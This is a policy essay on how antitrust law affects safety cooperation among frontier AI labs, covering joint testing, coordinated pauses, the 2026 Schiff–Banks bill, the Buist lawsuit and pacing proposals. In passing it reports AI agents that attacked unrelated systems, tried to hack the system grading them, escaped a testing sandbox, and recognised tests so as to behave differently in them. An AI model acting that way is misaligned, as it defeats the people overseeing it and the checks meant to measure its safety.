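Labs have become cautious about cooperating against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. American labs accuse Chinese ones of doing this on a vast scale through fake accounts. According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. The forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified in June 2026 that members had been "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it (quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*). They had some reason for caution.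 A lab acts alone if it uses shared evidence to decide for itself which accounts to close, but if the labs agree on a common blacklist, a customer put on it by mistake could sue them for a boycott.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain this restriction, though the labs may not have wanted to show a competitor their next product. Testing before release would be much more useful, because the developer could still fix what the other lab found. An independent tester could examine both labs' unreleased models and tell each developer only about its own, which would keep most of the safety benefit and remove most of the legal risk.

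In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already gives joint research some protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government and later lose a case also pay only actual damages rather than triple, which would reduce the $300 million in the earlier example to $100 million. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover joint work on tests and benchmarks. But the act protects people who make or carry out a contract, and Just Security objects that a researcher who has just found a flaw in several labs' models can't wait for a contract.

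### Standards that are too strict, or too lax

Competition law usually lets rivals write technical standards together, and a common testing standard would let customers and regulators compare models. But competitors have abused safety standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit who feared competition from plastic had packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its widely used electrical code. The Supreme Court let the injured plastics company sue. An AI standard that no open-weight model could meet might have a similar effect, so Gomez's complaint about who writes the standards also has legal force.

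Rivals can also break competition law by agreeing not to exceed a safety standard. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. Frontier labs would risk similar fines if they agreed on a common safety test and also promised not to advertise or apply stricter ones. The chapter on sustainability standards in the Commission's guidelines addresses both dangers by requiring that any company be free to take part, that outsiders not be forced to comply, and that participants remain free to apply stricter standards.

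A standard should therefore be a minimum that anyone can meet or exceed. The American act on joint research also protects organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in those organisations, so a lab would still have to monitor what its employees agreed to at meetings.

Standards are riskiest when they govern what members sell. For example, an agreement not to release any model that fails a test is a conditional promise to restrict output, whereas a recommendation that every developer publish its test results leaves each lab free to decide on a release.

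### Pausing after a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) sets out the most detailed scheme for a pause that Felstead discusses. Under the scheme, evaluators test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. If the model fails, its developer stops training it, does not release it and pauses work on similar models. The other developers hear about the failure and pause their own similar models. Nobody publishes related research in the meantime. The developers study the dangerous ability and add safeguards, and each resumes work once it meets certain safety thresholds.

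Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme, and the legal risk depends on which one the labs choose.

In the mildest version, each lab decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure but without promising anything. Felstead sees little legal risk in this because there is no agreement, but also little benefit because a lab that stops alone mostly gives its place to another. The legal risk grows if each lab announces that it will stop as soon as the others do. A court could treat such announcements as an offer and acceptance, particularly if the labs had been talking to one another.

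In another version, the labs sign a contract to have their models tested, report failures to each other and pause. This would probably work better, but Felstead considers the legal risk substantial because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they develop and sell. Features such as firm commitments, notices, verification and penalties for cheating make the pause credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement.

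Each lab could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test all the labs' models and tell every lab to pause if any model failed. Felstead finds this more defensible because an independent auditor would apply objective criteria. But each lab would still be promising to stop when a rival's model failed, and separate contracts do not help much if each lab signs only because it knows the others will.

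In the last version, the law requires the pause. Labs that obey it do not need an agreement with anyone, so they do not violate Section 1.

The strongest argument against applying the per se rule to a contract is that courts reserve the rule for practices they know well, and they have never seen this one. The Supreme Court has also accepted that some industries need cooperation to have a product at all, as a football league needs common rules. That comparison is weak, since labs release models every few months without agreeing on when to stop. Even if the labs escaped the per se rule, courts would apply the rule of reason, under which the engineers' case is still an obstacle to a safety defence.

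Even a modest delay can raise the problem. Just Security notes that a presidential order asks labs to give the government 30 days to examine a new frontier model before release. Suppose several labs would prefer to allow 90 days. A lab that did so alone would fall 60 days behind its rivals, so none of them does. If they all agreed to 90 days, they would be coordinating their release dates.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

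OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead calls this the "Assist Clause". Under the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

If OpenAI had promised only to stop competing, it would be acting alone. But it also promised to help its rival, which would be hard to do without the rival's agreement, and its charter says it would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements". Felstead concludes that such an agreement might unlawfully restrict output, because one of the few frontier labs would stop competing by arrangement with another. If OpenAI handed over most of its engineers and computers, authorities might instead treat the deal as a merger. The labs might prefer that, because they would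 get a decision in advance.

The clause is also vague. It does not define which projects are value-aligned or how close is "close", and OpenAI would presumably decide both. A court would have trouble telling whether OpenAI had stopped competing for the sake of safety or to side with one lab against the others. Felstead sees reason to think OpenAI may never apply the clause.

### Does legal doubt really stop the labs?

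In 2023 Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group. Just Security reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also described antitrust law as an obstacle, and that employees of leading labs often say off the record that their companies' lawyers hold them back. It also cites a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI predicted that cautious legal teams were unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary employees of rival labs.

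A lab could withhold a safety warning from its rivals even if it would probably win in court. Suppose its lawyer thinks that passing on the warning has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs $200 million. The expected cost is $2 million. If the warning would save the lab only $500,000, the lab keeps quiet even though the warning would save the public $50 million.

Most of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the answer. The labs would benefit from weaker antitrust law whether or not the current law deters them from cooperating, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls their request for an exemption a ruse. The Just Security article discloses that its authors developed a legislative proposal on the subject and advised the sponsors of the Senate bill. It acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also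 limit cooperation. Meserole's testimony is more specific than most, but he speaks for an organisation of large labs.

A lab could help show whether antitrust law prevents safety cooperation by publishing a legal memo that had stopped a particular exchange, or by asking the Justice Department for a ruling on a concrete plan. Just Security gives no example of a lab that asked and was refused, though it explains that the procedure often takes too long for urgent problems. Labs have already shared information about threats and tested each other's models under existing law. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks they have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The evidence is enough to justify clearer rules on warnings and tests, which would do little harm to competition, but not to show that the law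 is the main reason labs do not pause together.

Cybersecurity provides older and more neutral evidence. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information on cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies published a statement that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing, and Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. But the statement deals with technical details such as suspicious internet addresses, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that it does not adequately cover ways to get around an AI model's safeguards. Just Security says that the act, which is about traditional cybersecurity, does not cover the new risks from AI.

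### Guidelines that disappeared

From 2000 to 2024, American companies could consult the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The guidelines explained how the agencies would judge a joint project, though without mentioning AI, and set out "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not object. One zone covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. If there are five frontier labs, at most two could have worked together within this zone. Felstead thinks zones with such limits would not help the labs much, since cooperation on safety works best when nearly all of them take part.

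The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. According to Williams Mullen's *New Antitrust Collaboration Guidelines Comment Deadline Approaches*, they said new case law, technology and business arrangements had made the guidelines obsolete, and told companies to rely on statutes and court decisions instead. Ferguson and Holyoak, then in the minority at the FTC, objected. As chairman, Ferguson later said the decision came "entirely out of spite and resentment" and had left millions of businesses without guidance.

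In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public whether they should issue new guidance and what it should contain. The questions mention algorithmic pricing and data sharing but not AI safety. The agencies accepted comments until 21 May, a month longer than planned (Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026)). Several groups raised AI safety anyway. The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a safe harbour that would cover AI security and ordinary safety problems such as invented answers, but not agreements on price or output, so a joint pause would get no protection.

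The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, Law360 reported. That is a fair position, but it leaves both sides waiting, because the labs want to know the rules before they propose anything specific.

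### What the Schiff–Banks bill would allow

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, S. 5105 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The companion bill, H.R. 9914 (U.S. House, 2026), went to the Judiciary Committee. Its supporters include Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who also introduced the FRONTIER Act. Senator Banks's office (2026) published praise for the bill from the software industry.

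The bill applies to six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, distilling or weaponising AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of these dangers
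- weak protection against unauthorised access that could lead to one of them, or that benefits one of the four countries.

Companies could share information about these risks and help each other address them. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, which would cover most forms of pause. In both cases, reducing the risk would have to be their exclusive purpose, with "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action serving any other. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove this and show they had acted in good faith.

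Before a delay, labs would also have to notify the Justice Department and describe the danger and the planned restriction. But the bill does not require them to wait for an answer, set an end date or publish the notice, which would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Smaller developers could face a joint decision by their largest competitors without seeing the reasons.

The U.S. Senate bill's prohibition on price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts covers exchanges of information and assistance but not joint delays. The requirement that labs act solely for safety should still stop them from using a pause as cover for price-fixing, but it would be simpler to extend the prohibition to delays. The prohibition could also complicate the sponsors' favourite example. If labs share evidence of distillation and then jointly refuse to serve the suspects, a court would have to decide whether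 the refusal is protected assistance or a forbidden boycott.

The Justice Department could ask a court to stop companies that fail to prove a good purpose. If they prove one, the department would have to show that their action is likely to increase the bill's six kinds of risk overall, and harm to competition would not be enough. The bill clearly puts safety ahead of competition, but it gives the decision to antitrust lawyers, who would need experts to tell them whether a delay had improved safety.

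Just Security argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The burden of proof is a strong protection, because labs always have commercial motives too, and a lab behind its rivals gains from any pause. It may even be too strong, since a cautious lawyer who now worries about a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit may also worry about later having to prove a pure motive.

The official record lists the bill only as introduced. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to put a narrow exemption for AI companies into the annual defence policy bill. An American exemption would not protect labs elsewhere, so labs that carried out a pause in Europe or India would still have to comply with the law there.

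### Guidance, exemption or duty?

| Route | What it gives the labs | Protection against private lawsuits | Could it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency guidelines | A general account of how officials would judge cooperation | Little | Officials could promise not to object, but courts might disagree |
| Letter from the Justice Department or FTC | Officials' view of one proposal | Little | In principle |
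| Notice under the 1993 research act | Rule of reason and single damages | Partial | No |
| Exemption as in S. 5105 | A defence, if they prove their purpose | Strong | Yes |
| Legal duty to pause | No need for an agreement | Strongest | Yes, on terms that lawmakers set |

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about this choice in November. Most rejected a special exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt letters from the agencies. One cited the engineers' case and warned that if officials began to trade competition against safety, they would soon have to consider every other social goal too. Another thought the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and preferred regulation in advance. The Chamber represents businesses and did not say how many experts answered, so these are informed opinions rather than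 a survey of the profession.

Guidelines would probably settle most of the doubt about whether rival labs can lawfully cooperate on warnings and tests. The agencies can issue them faster than Congress can pass a statute, and can amend them as the technology changes. But the agencies can also withdraw them without a replacement, as they did in 2024, and guidelines don't bind private plaintiffs. If labs still held back, Congress could exempt only the exchange of information, as it did for cybersecurity, and leave the legality of pauses to be decided separately.

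A letter suits a plan that the labs can describe in advance, such as a permanent arrangement for testing each other's unreleased models. It is less useful when a researcher discovers a dangerous flaw that needs urgent attention. The agencies could help by promising to answer urgent requests within days.

A legal duty to pause has large advantages over an exemption. It binds labs that would rather not join, and it lets lawmakers or a regulator decide what triggers the pause, instead of the companies that gain or lose from it. Competitors that have no dangerous model can carry on. Felstead calls such a duty the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Labs may lawfully campaign for it together, since the Supreme Court has long protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the competitors involved hope to profit from the result.

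An exemption would be useful if a danger appeared before lawmakers had acted. It would be easier to defend if a pause ended after, say, 60 days unless a public body with technical expertise renewed it, and if the labs had to publish at least a summary of their reasons.

### Advice for washing machines, not yet for AI

The CMA welcomed the Frontier Model Forum in its market study, but none of the authorities' studies explains which kinds of safety cooperation between labs are lawful. Market studies don't usually give legal advice, so this is a gap in the authorities' wider work more than a fault of the studies. In October 2023, a month after its first report on foundation models, the CMA published guidance on environmental agreements between competitors. It invited companies to seek an informal opinion on their plans, and committed not to fine those that had done so openly and heard no objection.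 It could make the same offer to labs that want to share the results of a failed safety test.

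## What happened when labs proposed a joint slowdown in 2026?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged rival labs to coordinate on the pace of AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive responded favourably. Within a week, four customers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had conspired to slow down. The labs also asked the US government for an exemption from antitrust law and got a scornful reply. By December, Anthropic was arguing for legislation and OpenAI for agreed limits on what AI can do.

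### A promise with a condition

Anthropic had raised the idea in early June. The company's *When AI builds itself* is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. This is a crude measure of progress because it counts trivial changes along with important ones.

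*AI is learning to build itself* (Williams, 2026) reports that an essay proposed an international mechanism through which the main developers could slow or temporarily suspend their most advanced work. According to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Anthropic thought a pause by one company would be ineffective and wanted all the labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. The legal site Lawfare quotes a market-leading lab, apparently Anthropic, as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner".

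A lab that makes such a promise tells its rivals what would make it stop, though it has not yet agreed on anything with them. The condition also requires someone to inspect each lab's work and tell the others whether it has slowed down.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a more detailed proposal on 12 September. He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded its work. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

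His plan has three steps, which the labs need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

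Amodei did not want labs to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. In 2026, he argued that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. An old objection to slowdowns is that labs might waste the extra time. The evaluators would help address this by letting outsiders see how labs used it.

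Anthropic committed to the first step alone, which needed no one's permission. The second step conflicts with competition law, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that a careful lab should not lose its competitive position to a reckless one. But the phrase is legally awkward for the labs, because cartels also let companies do less without losing their competitive position.

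Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead benefits from a slowdown that preserves the current ranking. This is a good reason for someone else to set the terms, but it does not make Amodei's warning false.

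### Three days from proposal to cooperation

Two days after the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports both remarks. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, according to Karpf.

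On 18 September four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on behalf of a proposed class of customers. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google broke Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products. They ask for triple damages, an order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

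The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and OpenAI's response as the acceptance. According to Stan, the essay also said some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs reply that no such waiver exists. They cite the request as evidence that the labs knew their conduct was risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent.

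It seems unfair to treat the request for a waiver as evidence of guilt, because that punishes a company for asking what the law allows. A careful lawyer might recommend a waiver even for a lawful conversation. Altman's remark is more damaging, though he may have meant that OpenAI would start with cooperation that needs no exemption.

The complaint does not allege that the labs' fears are fake, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove what executives really believe. The labs' defence is also difficult, because the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* makes even a sincere fear of competition a poor excuse for restricting it.

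### Did the labs agree, or only say similar things?

Companies may lawfully respond to the same danger in the same way. Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents again escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. OpenAI had its own reason to stop, whatever its rivals did. If Anthropic had stopped that week because it found a similar fault, the two pauses would have looked coordinated but would not have been an agreement.

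The Supreme Court made such cases harder to bring in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone customers had alleged that regional companies conspired to stay out of one another's territories. The Court threw out the complaint because each company might have had its own reasons for staying in its territory. Plaintiffs must give facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour.

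But an agreement does not have to be secret or written down. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all their names on it, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices and other terms on competing cinemas. The Court found that the distributors had conspired, because each knew that the plan required the others to take part and went along with it. The plaintiffs in *Buist* can argue that Amodei's essay was a similar request, addressed to the whole industry.

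In the cinema case, the operator named specific terms and the distributors largely carried them out. The *Buist* plaintiffs still lack comparable evidence. Amodei proposed limits on the rate of progress without saying what the limits should be, so praising the idea doesn't commit a lab to any particular pace.

Lehane's remark is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence because it describes several weeks of contact between rivals. The judge may well want to know what they discussed. The labs were probably within the law if they exchanged warnings about escaping agents or worked out what to ask of Congress, but they face much greater legal risk if they discussed when to release their next models. The remark also names Google DeepMind, whereas Musk's favourable response is weak evidence that SpaceXAI promised anything.

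The FTC could have acted even without an agreement, because it sometimes treats an unaccepted invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition. Private plaintiffs cannot bring that charge under the FTC Act. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, of using a call with investors to offer its main rival terms for ending a price war. Amodei's essay differs in an important way, because he wrote that the legally difficult steps would need government support.

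### What did subscribers lose?

The plaintiffs say the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not object to labs asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

Slower improvement can harm customers. Suppose a subscriber would value an upgrade at an extra $5 a month, and an unlawful agreement delays it by three months. The subscriber loses $15, which the law would triple to $45 in damages. For ten million subscribers, damages would come to $450 million.

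Proving the loss would be much harder than calculating it. The plaintiffs filed six days after the essay, which left little time for an agreed slowdown to delay anything, although Lehane's remark suggests that the contacts began earlier. The plaintiffs would have to show which upgrade came late and why. For example, customers may have waited longer for a new model when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the model's faults gave the company an independent reason for the delay. The plaintiffs may therefore be more likely to win an order against a future slowdown than damages, provided they can show that an agreement exists and threatens them.

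Stan wrote two days after the filing, when the plaintiffs' allegations were untested. The defendants' first chance to end a case like this is usually a motion to dismiss, where the judge would decide whether the public statements plausibly suggest an agreement. If the judge rejects the motion, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages, and the case would no longer depend on what executives said in public.

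### "Moat-digging"

Attempts to get legal protection had begun before the essay, with the Schiff–Banks bill and the senators' effort on the defence bill that Gold reported. The labs then approached Congress and federal regulators. Law360 reports that they wanted a "broad exemption" from antitrust liability for a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than the narrow waiver for certain conversations that Amodei had suggested. Either the labs asked for more than he had, or he and Law360 saw the same request differently.

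Regulators could not have given the labs full antitrust protection, because customers could still sue. Informal encouragement from the White House would not protect the labs either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials knew of their scheme or tacitly approved it. The government mediation that Amodei wanted would need a statute to protect the labs.

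The Defense Production Act already provides something similar. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But the act is mainly meant to increase production of what the country needs, so it would be a strange basis for an agreement to develop AI more slowly.

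Law360 attributes the phrase "moat-digging" to the Trump administration as a whole. In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily overcome, so the administration was accusing the labs of wanting protection from competition. The FTC's chairman had made a similar accusation in September.

Whether a slowdown would protect the leading labs depends on which developers it covers. If only the four defendants slowed down, smaller developers could catch up. But if newcomers had to slow down too, the leaders would keep their lead while spending less to defend it. The administration's suspicion is therefore more convincing as an objection to industry-wide limits than to a pause by the leaders alone.

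The White House preferred self-regulation. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord there on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This kind of accord is fairly safe under antitrust law because better internal controls don't require any company to sell less, but it does little to reduce the pressure to race.

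Hanley and Rao dismissed the labs' request as a ruse, but in their Washington Monthly article of 7 October they propose a way to structure safety talks until there is "real leadership" in Washington. They argue that labs can talk about safety without an exemption, which is plausible for warnings and tests. A promise to slow down is harder to fit into such talks, because structuring them well does not make an agreement to restrict competition lawful.

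### What the Chamber asked its experts

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its antitrust panel how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. The experts could answer that existing law was enough or that the firms needed "an exemption or guidance". Most wanted guidance but no exemption, and the second option combined the two, so their written explanations are more useful than their choice of option.

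One expert thought a standard-setting organisation might be able to deal with safety concerns under current law. Another warned that industry has long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. A third favoured guidance but lacked confidence in "today's antitrust agencies". At least one would accept an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if labs coordinated without clear rules.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce chose the panel itself. The Chamber's *the prompt report* (2025) describes the panelists as leading antitrust experts from across the political spectrum, including senior enforcers from seven administrations and former leaders of both federal agencies. They share a belief that competition is important, and they answer a new question every few weeks. The Chamber published their answers about AI without names.

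The experts' backgrounds qualify them to judge whether a court would accept an exemption's wording and how companies might abuse it, but not whether AI is dangerous enough to need a slowdown. The Chamber also left out a third option, a law requiring labs to slow down, although one expert brought up advance regulation anyway.

### From a waiver to a law

In September, Amodei's second step was for labs to coordinate, with government support. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, describes the same step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He now proposed legislation with five elements:

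- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier.

This answers the main legal objection to the September plan, because labs would not need an agreement with one another to follow a law. It also partly answers Karpf, because elected officials would have the final say, although Anthropic would still help write the rules.

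Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", whereas Anthropic had considered a temporary suspension in June. A slowdown differs less from a pause in law than one might expect, because customers lose some of the benefits of competition whether the labs agree to improve their products at half the usual speed or to stop for a while.

He gave more attention this time to what a lab can do alone. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other first steps towards following the proposed framework voluntarily. He also described how competition for staff can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have told them.

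The CMA's version of the claim that competition encourages safety is about customers, while this one is about the researchers labs want to hire. Those researchers can judge some precautions that customers never see, and may care about harm to strangers. But the evidence is Amodei's own account of his recruiting, and he admits that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. Recruits are also more likely to get a lab to improve its testing than to delay a profitable model by six months.

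### OpenAI proposes a ceiling

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

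Their suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model might have a perplexity of 5. A limit could therefore bar any lab from training a model with a perplexity below 5 on a particular set of texts until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough.

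Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A lab could keep its model's text prediction just short of the limit and then train the model to be much better at hacking.

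Kaplan's objection is persuasive, but other measures have problems too. Computing power is easier to measure, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Kaplan, and some of these advanced the frontier. A compute limit at California's threshold would have missed them. Tests of dangerous abilities come closer to measuring the danger itself, but models can recognise tests and behave differently in them.

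Amodei's and OpenAI's designs would also affect contestability differently. Suppose one lab scores 100 on an ability scale and another scores 80. If each may improve by at most 10 points a year, the second can't catch up as long as the first improves by the full 10. If instead no lab may go above 105 without better safeguards, the second can catch up while the first works on safety.

A cap on capability is therefore better for labs that are behind than a limit on speed, and newcomers could reach the cap too. But it might also bring more labs to the edge of what is safe at the same time. Anthropic was leading when Amodei proposed limiting the rate of progress, so each company's proposal happens to suit its position. That is a reason to examine both proposals carefully, but it isn't evidence that either company is insincere.

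### How would each design fare in law?

The table gives rough estimates for the United States, since no court has ruled on any of these designs.

| Proposal | What would labs promise each other? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conditional promise of June | Nothing, until another lab accepts the condition | Moderate, and higher if rivals respond in kind |
| Evaluators inside each lab | Nothing | Low, if they keep each lab's secrets |
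| Agreed limits on the rate of progress | To improve their products more slowly | High |
| White House accord | Better controls and audits | Low |
| OpenAI's agreed ceiling | To stop at a limit until safeguards are adequate | High, but easier to defend if each lab can pass it alone |
| Speed limits set by Congress | Nothing | Very low |

OpenAI's proposal depends most on details that Altman and Brockman would still have to settle. A limit on model capabilities looks more like a maximum standard for the product than a minimum standard for safety, so it is much harder to defend. But the limit would work more like a safety test if an independent body judged the safeguards and any lab that satisfied it could go ahead without waiting for its rivals. Labs would still compete, partly to develop good safeguards first. If the labs themselves decided when everyone could move on, a slow lab could hold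 back a faster and safer one.

A victory for the labs in *Buist* would not protect them abroad. The European Commission would probably be sceptical, because its top antitrust enforcer believes that competition in AI reduces risk. EU law also bans "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. In 2016 the Commission accepted commitments from 14 container shipping lines after raising concerns that their public announcements of planned price increases could help them coordinate. The shipping lines did not admit wrongdoing, but the case shows that the Commission can object to signals even when companies make them entirely in public.

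UK law has a similar ban, and India's Competition Act counts even an informal understanding as an agreement. Labs that avoid a contract to reduce their legal risk in California might still face legal trouble in the UK, the EU or India. An American speed limit would give them a much better defence in all three, because they could show they had slowed down to obey the law.

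## Could remedies that open access weaken controls on dangerous models?

In the year before the labs sought permission to slow down together, a US court and the European Commission ordered Google and Meta to open parts of their businesses to competing AI companies. Access remedies like these require a company to supply a product to other companies, make it work with their products, or share data with them. They can conflict with safety controls, because a lab that worries about misuse wants to choose who may use its model and to be able to cut off their access.

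Remedies that open access conflict with controls on dangerous models less often than one might expect, because competitors can usually get what they need without a copy of a frontier model. They do conflict when a remedy gives others a dangerous model's weights (its trained parameters), or forces a lab to supply a model before the lab knows how dangerous it is.

### Which safety controls does each remedy touch?

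Labs limit misuse by checking who their customers are, releasing a model to a small group before offering it widely, monitoring how people use it, withdrawing it if something goes wrong, and protecting the weights from theft. The table compares these controls with the access remedies that authorities use or might consider. The last column is a judgement, not a legal ruling.

| Access remedy | Safety control it touches | Is there a conflict? |
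|---|---|---|
| Duty to supply a model through an interface | Customer checks, staged release | Avoidable once the lab has tested the model, real before then |
| Duty to hand over a model's weights | Monitoring, withdrawal, protection of weights | Real if the model is dangerous |
| Interoperability between AI assistants and phones or apps | Customer checks, withdrawal | Avoidable |
| Sharing of search data | Checks on recipients | Avoidable, and mostly about privacy |
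| Portability of a user's own data | Monitoring, slightly | Almost absent |
| Fair access to cloud computing | Customer checks, protection of weights | Avoidable |
| Public support for open-weight models | Monitoring, withdrawal | Real if the model is dangerous, otherwise absent |

Under a duty to supply, a lab's control over a dangerous model depends largely on what it has to hand over. If the lab gives competitors access through an interface, it can still monitor their prompts and close their accounts, but it can do neither once they have the weights.

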